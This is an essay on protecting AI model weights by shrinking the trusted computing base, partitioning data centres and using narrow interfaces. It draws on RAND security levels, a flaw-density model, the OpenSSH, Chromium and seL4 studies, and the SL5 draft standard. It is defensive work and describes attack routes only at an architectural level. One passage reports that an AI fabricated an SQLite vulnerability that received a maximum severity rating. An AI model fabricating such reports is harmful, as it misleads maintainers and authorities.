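# Reducing the trusted computing base to protect AI model weights: isolation and narrow interfaces

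## What the trusted computing base is and what it contains when a model is served

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a stated security property to hold. Security engineers have tried to keep it small since the early 1970s, because people can only examine a mechanism thoroughly if it is small. The idea now also applies to protecting AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are often an AI company's most valuable possession, and on an ordinary server a great deal of code could copy the files that hold them. Reducing the TCB means cutting most of that code off from the weights and leaving a few simple operations as the only way to use them.

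### Why the theft of weights is unlike most breaches

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND argues for protecting weights ahead of other assets. The weights combine the results of all the computing time, training data and improvements in method that went into the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model has to obtain all of those inputs again, while a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

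A company cannot revoke a stolen model the way it can cancel stolen passwords or replace stolen keys. The copy keeps working for whoever has it. Leading models have already leaked once or twice, depending on how one counts. RAND points to the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, neither of which could be undone. The owner also loses the use of request filters, usage logs and account suspensions, because these run on the owner's machines. Refusals trained into the model are copied with it, but whoever holds the weights can train them out.

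Weights are also easier to protect than other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with knowledge of how to build a model, which sits in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A short chat can give some of that knowledge away. Weights are a single digital artifact, terabytes in size for a leading model. Companies use them constantly, but most uses do not require anyone to read them. A customer, for example, needs only the model's answer. The approach depends on people being able to use the weights without reading them.

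### Trusted and trustworthy

A system has a separate trusted computing base for each security property. The web server that receives users' messages reads every prompt, so it belongs to the base for users' privacy. If it can only send text to another machine and get text back, an attacker who takes full control of it still does not have the weights, so it is outside the base for the weights' confidentiality. The cooling system belongs to the base for keeping the service running, but normally plays no part in keeping secrets.

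The word "trusted" misleads newcomers because a trusted component need not be trustworthy. A component is trusted if it can break the security property by failing or behaving maliciously, and trustworthy if people have good grounds to think it will do neither. A buggy graphics driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges is trusted but not very trustworthy. A pocket-calculator program with a proof of correctness and no access to anything is trustworthy, but nobody needs to trust it. A defender can therefore make the trusted parts more trustworthy through testing, review or proof, or rearrange the system to rely on fewer of them, which also leaves less to review.

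### Where the idea comes from

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote up the findings of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked doors and guarded cables were no answer to the threat the panel had in mind, a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to run programs. The defence had to sit in whatever controls those programs. The panel proposed that the system check every reference a program makes, whether to data, to a device or to another program, against a list of what that program's user may do. It called this idea a reference monitor, and it set three requirements for any mechanism that implements one:

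- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system invokes it on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test, and for them to be sure that the analysis is complete.

This mechanism had a size limit because the system's security depended entirely on it, and nobody would have grounds to certify the system without establishing that the mechanism worked in every case. Testing could not show that it did. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but Anderson pointed out that if one team had failed, the only honest conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown.

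The study's worked example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call on the operating system to read a file or print a page, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions with its supporting software, which Anderson judged too much for anyone to analyse completely. Any program that runs while the check is off becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. This rule still decides what counts as part of the trusted computing base.

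The study also described an early version of the remedy, a secure query service that Anderson thought the Air Force could run on machines it could already buy. Users would have to be limited to submitting queries, with no way to write programs, and the query software would have to check every reference to the data. The remaining danger was a hidden trap door in the query software or the operating system underneath. A chat service built on a language model is in much the same position. Its customers can only send and receive text, which protects the service until a flaw in the underlying system lets one of them do more.

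Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder turned such lessons into general principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is economy of mechanism, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* state as "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." A flaw that opens an unwanted path to data does not show up in normal use, so someone has to inspect the protection code line by line, and that only works on a small design. Another principle is least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from an error or an attack and leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unforeseen ways.

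Saltzer and Schroeder also defined a protected subsystem as a collection of data and procedures in its own domain, where only those procedures can access the inside of the data and outsiders can call them only at designated entry points. A model behind a narrow interface fits this definition, with the weights as the data. A narrow interface is a small, fixed set of simple operations that is the only way to use a protected resource.

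The term "trusted computing base" became official in the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1983, revised in 1985 and commonly known as the Orange Book. It defines the base as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For its more demanding classes of system, it repeats the reference monitor's requirements and requires designers to keep code that isn't needed to enforce the policy out of the base. Current usage emphasizes failure, so the base also includes any component whose flaws could undo the policy, such as a printer driver that enforces nothing but can access all of memory.

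### One request through an ordinary serving system

Anderson's rule about unchecked code can be used to list what the trusted computing base contains for a present-day model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual parts of an AI data centre and the threats to them. One can trace a user's message through those parts and ask what an attacker who controlled each one could reach.

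The message arrives at a web front end, which Guo and Tomlinson call the AI gateway. This software checks who the user is, counts usage, filters some content and routes the message to a server. It never needs the weights, but on an ordinary internal network, an attacker who takes over the gateway can start probing the machines that hold them. Whether the gateway belongs to the trusted computing base therefore depends on what those machines will accept from it.

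The message next reaches the inference server, the program that runs the model. At startup, the server fetched the weights from storage, using whatever password or key the storage system requires, and passed them through its own memory to the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. It now splits the message into tokens (fragments of words), groups it with other users' requests and sends the batch to the accelerators. Anyone who can run code inside this program can read the weights. That includes the people who write its Python libraries, because a library runs with all the access of the program that loads it. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, one of the most common of these libraries, through a malicious dependency named torchtriton.

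The inference server uses the accelerators through a driver, part of which normally runs inside the operating system with full privileges. The operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. Where several virtual machines share a computer, software called a hypervisor runs them and keeps them apart, and it can ordinarily read the memory of each one. Guo and Tomlinson say that one of the main threats to shared AI hardware is the "breakout attack", in which an intruder escapes from a container or virtual machine to the host or to neighbouring memory.

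Firmware sits lower still and is easy to forget. A server's baseboard management controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the main operating system and can change boot settings and install firmware updates. Guo and Tomlinson report flaws in these controllers that leak credentials, give full remote access or open a way into the host. Malicious code planted in the firmware that starts the machine, usually of a type called UEFI, can survive both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard drive. Network cards, storage controllers and accelerators also have their own firmware.

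The accelerators hold the weights in memory for as long as the model runs. If nobody clears that memory properly between jobs, the next customer on a shared chip may find data left by the previous one. A large model is spread over many accelerators, and the fast links between machines can move data directly from one machine's memory to another's. It is therefore prudent to count the whole group of machines as a single unit in the trusted computing base.

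The answer then returns to the user as text. The trusted computing base also includes systems that the user's message need not pass through but that can expose the weights. Schedulers such as Kubernetes decide which code runs on which machine. The storage system holds the master copy of the weights and sends it to any program with the right credentials. Administrators have monitoring consoles, repair tools and accounts that give them access to nearly everything else.

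In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo puts the codebases of leading AI labs at up to billions of lines. The article behind that figure describes Google's company-wide repository, and only a fraction of such a repository ever runs on a serving machine, so the figure is a loose upper bound. GCOS III, at 300,000 instructions, was already too large to analyze completely. Instructions and lines are different units, but a serving system would have to be a tiny part of a modern codebase to be smaller than that.

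Under the principle of least privilege, each component should have only the access it needs to do its job. Only the arithmetic on the accelerators needs the values of the weights. The operating system, the hypervisor and a Python logging library don't need them, but they have access by default on a general-purpose computer.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much of this a company must fix depends on which attackers it expects. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is likely to protect against most operations by the class with the same number, and includes the measures of the levels below it. The current framework, including the SL5 standard of 2026, originated in these levels.

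| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access control, access logs, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage on servers only, encryption keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Dedicated machines, no direct read access even for authorised staff |
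| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, special hardware at every external interface, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, or tamper-resistant devices that cannot output the weights |

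The framework is structured expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 ways an attacker might get at weights, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nobody has settled that dispute by measurement, and the levels are not meant to settle it. RAND offers them for calibration and states that they are not a compliance standard.

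Code size becomes a central concern at SL3, where the main theme is shrinking the attack surface, the points where an attacker can send input to a system or otherwise act on it. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." Any code that touches the weights should allow only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, and any outside code it does use should be well established.

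Under RAND's approach, staff can no longer read the weights directly, but they can work with them in three other ways. They can call functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes text and returns the model's output. They can run any code in an environment that caps the total amount of data coming out. Or they can work freely on a computer without network connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Certifying functions is harder than it sounds, because a function that looks harmless can still expose the weights. For example, someone could repeatedly call a function that returns one weight by its position until they had all of them. RAND also acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, give full access to the weights and fit none of these options.

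At SL4, the weights move to a single device or a whole data centre that is physically separate from the outside world except for a defined set of connections. Each connection passes through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. In 1970s terms, this amounts to taking the operating system out of the trusted computing base.

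RAND introduces confidential computing at the same level. Confidential computing processes data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the operating system and hypervisor cannot read. RAND sets several conditions for its use. The hardware must resist physical attack, and the key that encrypts the weights must originate in the protected area and never leave it. Only audited, signed code may run there, and that code may output only the model's response. The accelerators of 2024 did not meet the condition on physical attack, and RAND did not consider the technology ready for production. The experts still overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step, and such agreement was rare in the study.

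RAND proposes a variant of the hardware security module (HSM) for SL5. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses cryptographic keys on request and is designed never to reveal them. The variant would hold the weights themselves and support running the model and limited further training, but it would have no operation for exporting the weights. RAND rated this design far more robust than its other proposals, largely because it reduces the attack surface the most. However, RAND knew of no working example, and it left open how such devices would share weights during training or keep them from leaking through the results.

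Besides attacks on code, RAND's list of routes to the weights includes bribery, burglary and a forgotten copy on a less guarded server. Effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. With a narrow interface, a bribed employee can take only what the interface gives, but the interface does not protect a forgotten copy.

Later work has kept the same priorities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities in AI security. It placed confidential computing fourth, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a stated property) ninth. This ranking and the 2024 study are not fully independent, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both.

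The larger change is in what people think they can build. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. By August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that operators could build SL5 facilities with proven technologies, using strict partitioning, one-way data links and formally verified protocols between the parts. The 2026 claim is narrower, covering only facilities that would run already trained models on fixed software, with limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They still need detailed design and prototyping.

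## Why less trusted code leaves fewer ways to steal the weights

A trusted computing base should be small because one flaw anywhere in it can be enough for an attacker to steal the weights. The attacker can choose which part to attack, so the defender has to get every part right.

More code also means more bugs. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, cite estimates that range from 0.5 bugs per thousand lines at best to an average of 6. Even at the lowest rate, there would be about 13,000 bugs in the 26 million lines of the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privileges. Most bugs are no use to a thief, but some are, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

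Anderson's panel also argued that people can completely check only small code, and size limits mathematical proof even more. According to *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), the original proof for seL4, a kernel of roughly 9,000 lines, took about 12 person-years, and the effort grows with the square of the code's size. At that rate, ten times as much code would take 1,200 person-years. This estimate assumes that people write the proofs. AI systems could greatly reduce the effort, but a smaller program would still require less proof.

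### A model of flaws and code size

A simple model shows how much a given cut is worth. Suppose each trusted line has the same small chance ρ of containing a flaw that would let an attacker reach the weights, independently of every other line. With L trusted lines, the expected number of such flaws is ρL. Each line is clean with probability 1 − ρ, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − ρ)^L. For small ρ this is very nearly

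P(no exploitable flaw) = e^(−ρL)

If code has one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines, a trusted base of 10 million lines has 100 expected flaws, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. This illustrative rate is a fiftieth of the lowest bug density above, so it assumes that only one bug in 50 is useful to a thief, even in very good code. Removing half of the code would be an enormous engineering project, but the remaining 5 million lines would still have 50 expected flaws, and the chance of none would still be effectively zero. With 20,000 lines, the expected number falls to 0.2 and the chance of none rises to 82%.

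Nobody has measured the true density for a system that serves a large model, so it is worth seeing how the chance of having no exploitable flaw changes with other values:

| Trusted lines | One flaw per 10,000 lines | One flaw per 100,000 lines | One flaw per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.005% |
| 5 million | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.7% |
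| 100,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 82% | 98% |

Halving a trusted base of 10 million lines would barely help at any of the three flaw densities. Whether 20,000 lines are few enough depends heavily on the flaw density. At one flaw per 10,000 lines, the operator would probably still lose the weights.

Cutting code starts to noticeably raise the chance of having no exploitable flaw once the expected number of flaws is down to around one. At the middle density, going from 40,000 lines to 20,000 raises that chance from 67% to 82%, and reaching 99% would require a base of about 1,000 lines. Because the chance depends only on the product of flaw density ρ and code size L, lowering the density can in principle substitute for cutting code. But an operator who kept all 10 million lines would have to remove 99.8% of the exploitable flaws to match the odds of the 20,000-line base.

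### How far the assumptions hold

Flaw density varies between components. The formula still works if one adds up the expected flaws of each component separately, but the value of a cut depends on which code it removes. Removing one parser for a complicated file format may eliminate many more flaws than removing a million lines of routine, well-tested code.

Flaws aren't independent either. A programmer who misunderstands an interface will probably make the same mistake each time they use it. If flaws came in groups of five, the base with 100 expected flaws would have 20 expected groups, and its chance of having no flaws would rise from 4 in 10^44 to about two in a billion. The 20,000-line base's chance would rise from 82% to 96%. Clustering improves the odds for a given number of flaws, but the larger base would still almost certainly have some.

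How the parts of the system combine matters more. In the model, the attacker succeeds if any component of the trusted base fails. If three components each have a 10% chance of being exploitable, there is a 27% chance that at least one is. If the attacker had to break all three in turn, the chance of success would be 0.1%.

That second figure assumes the barriers fail independently, but two layers of isolation that rely on the same kernel can fail together. Layering also works best when each barrier is small enough to have a real chance of being sound. At the middle density, two barriers of 5 million lines each almost certainly both have flaws. Adding the second one means an attacker needs more time and another exploit, but it hardly changes the chance that a way through exists. With two independent barriers of 20,000 lines each, the chance that both are flawed is only about 3%.

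Attackers can get through layers built from large programs, such as web browsers, by combining flaws. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an unreleased research model to develop demonstration attacks on several widely used programs. The attack on Google's Chrome combined four flaws to run code outside the browser's sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain a compromised part. This was done in a research setting, and nobody has confirmed its use in a real attack. The layers meant that the attack needed four flaws instead of one, but AI is making it easier to find that many.

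### What past flaws show

Researchers have tested the argument by checking which known flaws in ordinary software would still have mattered if less of the code had been trusted.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how they split the server of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, into two processes. The server needs special privileges for a few jobs, such as signing with the machine's private key. Before the split, it also held those privileges while it parsed data from strangers. In the new version, an unprivileged child process handles the network traffic, with an empty directory as its entire file system before login. For anything privileged, the child has to send a request to the second process, the monitor. The monitor checks each request against a short list that changes with the stage of the login, and it shuts down if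 the request isn't on it. The child can request a signature, but no request returns the key. An interface that returns a model's answers but never its weights works the same way.

Splitting OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged parts left 17,589 lines (68%) of the counted code, including outside libraries, without privileges and 8,391 lines (32%) with them. Provos and colleagues assumed that errors occur fairly evenly throughout the code and estimated that two thirds of future ones would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They also examined five known flaws and found that the split limited the damage from all of them. One was in an outside compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own source could not have found it. Logins took about as long as before the split.

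At one flaw per 100,000 lines, the split would raise the chance that the privileged part has no flaws from 77% to 92%. This cut helps because the program was already small, whereas halving a base of 10 million lines would not. But the calculation leaves out the operating system. Provos and colleagues assumed that the kernel's interface was secure, and a compromised child process can still attack the kernel through it. The kernel is far larger than OpenSSH, and all of it belongs in L. According to JFrog's *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation*, OpenSSH 5.9 reduced this exposure by adding a sandbox that further restricts the unprivileged process before login.

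*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes a similar design in a much larger program. Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, runs the code that interprets web pages, images and scripts in a sandboxed rendering engine of about 1,000,000 lines. Another 700,000 lines, which handle files, the network and the screen, stay in a privileged module. To evaluate this division, Barth, Jackson and Reis worked out where in Chromium each of the 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 would have fallen. They placed 87 in the rendering engine. Of the 129, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code. Of those 54, 38 (70%) would have been in the rendering engine and 11 in the privileged module, and they could not place the other five.

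If flaws were spread evenly across lines of code, 59% of the code-execution flaws that could be assigned to a component would be in the rendering engine, but 78% were. The comparison is loose because the flaws come from three other browsers and the line counts from Chromium. Still, it suggests that the designers moved the right code, and that their choice of code mattered as well as the amount.

The 11 flaws in the privileged module were harder to get rid of. Eight arose because the browser passed inputs to the operating system without checking them properly. Some part of the browser has to pass those inputs on, so Barth and colleagues concluded that moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped much.

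The 2008 design protected the user's files, but an attacker who took over the rendering engine could still read the cookies and saved passwords for every website. Chrome later began to keep different websites in separate processes, a change called Site Isolation that first shipped to desktop users in May 2018, according to PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*. An AI company could easily make the same mistake of leaving valuable data within an attacker's reach. A sandbox around the whole inference server protects the host computer, but an intruder who takes over the server can still read the weights.

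Biggs and colleagues turned to the operating system itself. They studied microkernels, which keep only the most basic functions in privileged mode and run drivers, file systems and network code as separate, restricted programs. Their sample was all 115 Linux vulnerabilities with a critical severity score, at least 9 out of 10, as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4, and asked whether each flaw could still harm a well-written application that needed the network, storage and a display. Two of them rated each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to rate. The other 112 came out as follows:

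| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the design alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the kernel also has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of a service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but still a threat to confidentiality or integrity | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

The best-known result is that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. For someone protecting weights, that figure overstates the benefit because it includes flaws that could still expose data. The 40% that the design would eliminate with a verified kernel understates the benefit because it leaves out flaws that could interrupt a service but not expose the weights. The ratings of individual flaws give a better estimate. Of the 43 flaws in the fourth row, 16 still threatened confidentiality. With the five unaffected flaws, that makes 21 of 112, or 19%, that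 could still expose the application's secrets.

Even 19% is probably too low for a model server. The imagined application used graphics hardware only to draw on a screen, whereas a model server sends the weights through the accelerator's driver, so a graphics driver flaw that didn't threaten the application's secrets could expose the weights.

The study has other weaknesses. The operating system was hypothetical, so the count includes none of the new flaws that its programmers would have introduced. The application was free of bugs and designed to distrust the services it used, which Biggs and colleagues admit is a best case. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. One of the raters was Heiser, who helped to develop seL4. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that commercial systems built on real microkernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY, have had critical vulnerabilities.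 I expect the direction of the result to hold despite these problems, but not the exact percentages.

### Whether size is the right thing to measure

Some security researchers think the focus on size is a mistake. In *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB* (2025), Ghosn and Kogias call it "a wild goose chase" for trusted execution environments. These environments are meant to stop data from leaking. A small trusted base is only a means to that end, and Ghosn and Kogias argue that it works poorly in practice. In the recent research they reviewed, nobody had fully verified all the code running inside such an environment. Auditing the code is hardly more practical, because each library depends on other libraries that keep changing. Cloud customers have also largely moved to confidential virtual machines, which put an entire operating system inside the protected area.

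They also argue that a small base isn't sufficient. Their example is a family of attacks called Ahoi, in which a malicious host sends the protected code unexpected interrupts, exceptions or signals. The attacks worked on confidential virtual machines with full operating systems and on stripped-down software designed to keep the base small. The small systems still needed to handle interrupts, so their developers had written simplified versions of the usual code without always considering how someone might attack it.

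Ghosn and Kogias would rather restrict what code can do than try to understand everything it does. They divide the software into modules that can communicate only in specified ways, and use hardware to enforce the boundaries. A numerical library inside an inference engine could then be any size, as long as it couldn't interact with the rest of the system.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Ghosn and Kogias object to the habit of counting all the code inside the protected area. But a module that can't leak the data is outside the trusted base for confidentiality, however large it is, so their modules are a way to shrink that base. In one of their two designs, a privileged intermediary checks all communication, and they accept that security then depends on "a single small privileged piece of code". The other design divides this job among trusted components for the network and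 storage, which must also work correctly.

Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* that stacking one isolation mechanism on another enlarges the trusted computing base. They propose having a single security monitor handle all of the isolation instead.

The objection is still partly right, because a tiny base can give the weights away if its interface is bad. RAND's example of a function that returns one weight at a time would need only a few lines of code, and none would have to contain a bug. The eight unchecked inputs in the browser study were also interface problems, and counting lines of code would not have revealed either problem.

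The numerical library is a less convincing example when the secret is the weights. The library helps compute the model's answer, which leaves the system, so a malicious library could hide pieces of the weights in the answer even without network access. The library must still be trusted unless something else limits or checks what goes out.

Line counts also don't measure code quality. The fault densities that Biggs and colleagues cite differ by a factor of 12, so 120,000 lines of the best code might have no more faults than 10,000 lines of average code. Exposure matters too, since an attacker can more easily reach a flaw in code that reads strangers' messages than one in code that runs once at startup. These are good reasons to estimate fault density separately for each component, but they don't justify keeping a component that the job doesn't require.

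Designers often shrink the trusted computing base by moving code out of it instead of deleting code. Splitting OpenSSH added about 3,000 lines, or 7%, and a microkernel system still needs drivers and a file system. The total number of bugs may rise, but the change helps protect the weights if the moved code loses the privileges it would need to reach them.

One of the Linux flaws was in a file system and could expose every file on the machine. On a microkernel, the file system would be a separate program, so the flaw could no longer crash the kernel, but the program could still read all the files it stored. It would therefore stay in the trusted base for confidentiality unless the application encrypted its files with a key that the file system didn't have. Likewise, a company that moves its storage software to another machine but leaves the weights there unencrypted still has to trust that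 software.

### What AI bug-finding changes

The model so far counts every exploitable flaw, even those no one finds. Large systems have had some protection because finding flaws took scarce experts a lot of time. If q is the chance that an attacker finds any particular exploitable flaw in time to use it, the chance that the attacker finds none in time is e^(−qρL).

With 100 flaws and a q of 1%, the defender has a 37% chance of escaping. If better tools raise q to 10%, that chance falls to 0.005%. The attacker's skill matters much less with the 20,000-line base from the earlier example, where the defender has an 82% chance of escaping even an attacker who finds every flaw.

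AI has made flaws much easier to find. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck said that researchers had found most of them with AI's help. Long-established products contributed to the rise. *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July, against 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Many of these flaws had probably been in the code for years.

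The raw totals warrant some caution. Part of the growth comes from more organisations being able to issue vulnerability numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker. Some reports are also wrong. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how an AI made up a flaw in the database software SQLite. The false report received the maximum severity score, US and Dutch authorities passed it on, and SQLite's creator had to press for its withdrawal.

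Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws on record. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck put the share at about 1.4% and said it had stayed stable. An earlier VulnCheck study found a similar share among flaws discovered with AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one of the firm's researchers concluded that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

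People who doubt that the trusted computing base must be very small can argue that a modest cut would be well worth making. If an attacker used an average of only 1.4 out of 100 exploitable flaws, there would be a 25% chance that the attacker used none. Halving the code would raise that chance to 50%. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in large programs, which lowers the density of flaws without removing any code.

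But 1.4% is a poor guide to the danger facing a particular AI company. It covers all software, including products few attackers care about, and counts only the attacks that somebody noticed. A state that wanted one company's weights could concentrate on the software that company uses. A stable share of a doubled total also means twice as many exploited flaws. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026). Google's researchers attributed the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws into working attacks, and less to an increase in previously unknown ones.

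Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public record of Anthropic's bug-finding programme. Of 37,966 reported findings, only 217 had the status "fixed" by November. Some of the rest were duplicates or mistakes, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Sorting good reports from bad ones also takes a lot of work. One team could plausibly scan all the code in a trusted base of 20,000 lines, check every report by hand and install every fix. It would be much harder to remove 99.8% of the exploitable flaws from 10 million lines while other programmers keep adding code.

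Defenders may have little time to fix a flaw even when they find it first. In November 2026, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw that Anthropic's scanner had discovered in Drupal, a system for running websites. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*. If an AI company took three days to patch a flaw, attackers could steal its weights in that time, and the patch would not recover them.

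## Dividing a data centre so that few machines can reach the weights

An AI company cannot run on 20,000 lines of software, but most of the software it uses does not need the weights. The company can therefore put the weights on a few machines and run everything else on others, which is called partitioning. Like the split in OpenSSH, partitioning takes code out of the trusted computing base without deleting any.

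Two designs from 2026 divide a data centre to defend against the strongest attackers in RAND's scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a company that is still training and studying its models. RAND's design for secure inference data centres is stricter, but it is only for running finished models.

The SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025. Its core team leads about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft. It consists of additions to SP 800-53, a widely used US government catalogue of security controls, and keeps the catalogue's labels, such as CM-7(5). The draft uses the term "covered models" for the models a company decides to protect at this level.

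### Deciding what goes inside

The first step is to list every copy of the weights, including stray ones. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' own computers sometimes still held weights.

The company then lists every job that uses the model and asks whether each one needs the values of the weights or only something computed from them. Thiergart and colleagues name four jobs that need the values: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model functions by examining its internals). These jobs go inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated subnetwork for systems with direct access to the weights. The rest of the company's protected work goes on the SL5 Network, a larger private network that surrounds the enclaves.

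| Job | Needs the covered weights? | Place in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning | Yes | Weight Enclave |
| Inference | Yes | Weight Enclave |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Yes | Weight Enclave |
| Writing and trying out new code | No | SL5 Network |
| Running experiments that an AI wrote | No | Confined machines on the SL5 Network |
| Running lower-risk models | No | SL5 Network |
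| Receiving data from outside | No | Physically separate staging area |
| Serving the public over the internet | Only the answers | None |

These jobs are still large bundles of software. For example, if the company moves a whole inference server into the enclave, it also brings in the tokenizer, which could have stayed outside. So the next step is to split these jobs into smaller parts and go through the list again.

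*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) is a set of slides from a project on protecting an AI data centre against state attackers. Comer and Young say they started from the losses they wanted to prevent, drew a generic design and the steps it had to carry out, and aggressively cut steps and features it could do without. They then defined what each controlling part must and must not do, and repeated the process.

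The draft's cap on how much data can leave an enclave works against this pruning. A program that reads a lot of the model's output may have to move inside to avoid using up the allowance, which adds its code to the trusted base even though the program never needed the weights.

### The boundaries in the SL5 draft

The outer boundary is an air gap. Control SC-7 prohibits any connection between the SL5 Network and an outside network. The network can still cover several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, as long as every site meets the same physical requirements. Encrypted links join the sites, and each link passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

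Inside this network, SC-7(21) isolates the Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues call them "air-gapped subnetworks", but they are not completely cut off, because approved code and requests to the model have to reach them. The isolation is therefore only as secure as the interface that lets these through. SC-7(10) caps outgoing data in case the other protections at that interface fail.

SC-32 requires the separation to be physical as well as logical. A purely logical division might consist of settings in a network switch, and an attacker who took over the switch could change them. If no cable connects two machines, changing the settings would not connect them. The draft does not specify how far apart the equipment has to be, so an enclave might need its own rack, room or building.

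With both boundaries in place, an attacker who takes over an employee's workstation is past the air gap but still has no direct access to the weights. The attacker can only use the operations that the enclave accepts from that workstation, or look for a flaw in the software that handles them. The inner boundary adds less protection if both boundaries use the same components, such as the same model of switch.

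Control CM-7(5) allows machines inside an enclave to run only the programs on a list kept by the company. Each program must first pass tests suited to attacks by states and receive a cryptographic signature, which lets the machine check that nobody has altered the approved version. The control also bans interactive coding environments, where a researcher can type a few lines of code and run them immediately.

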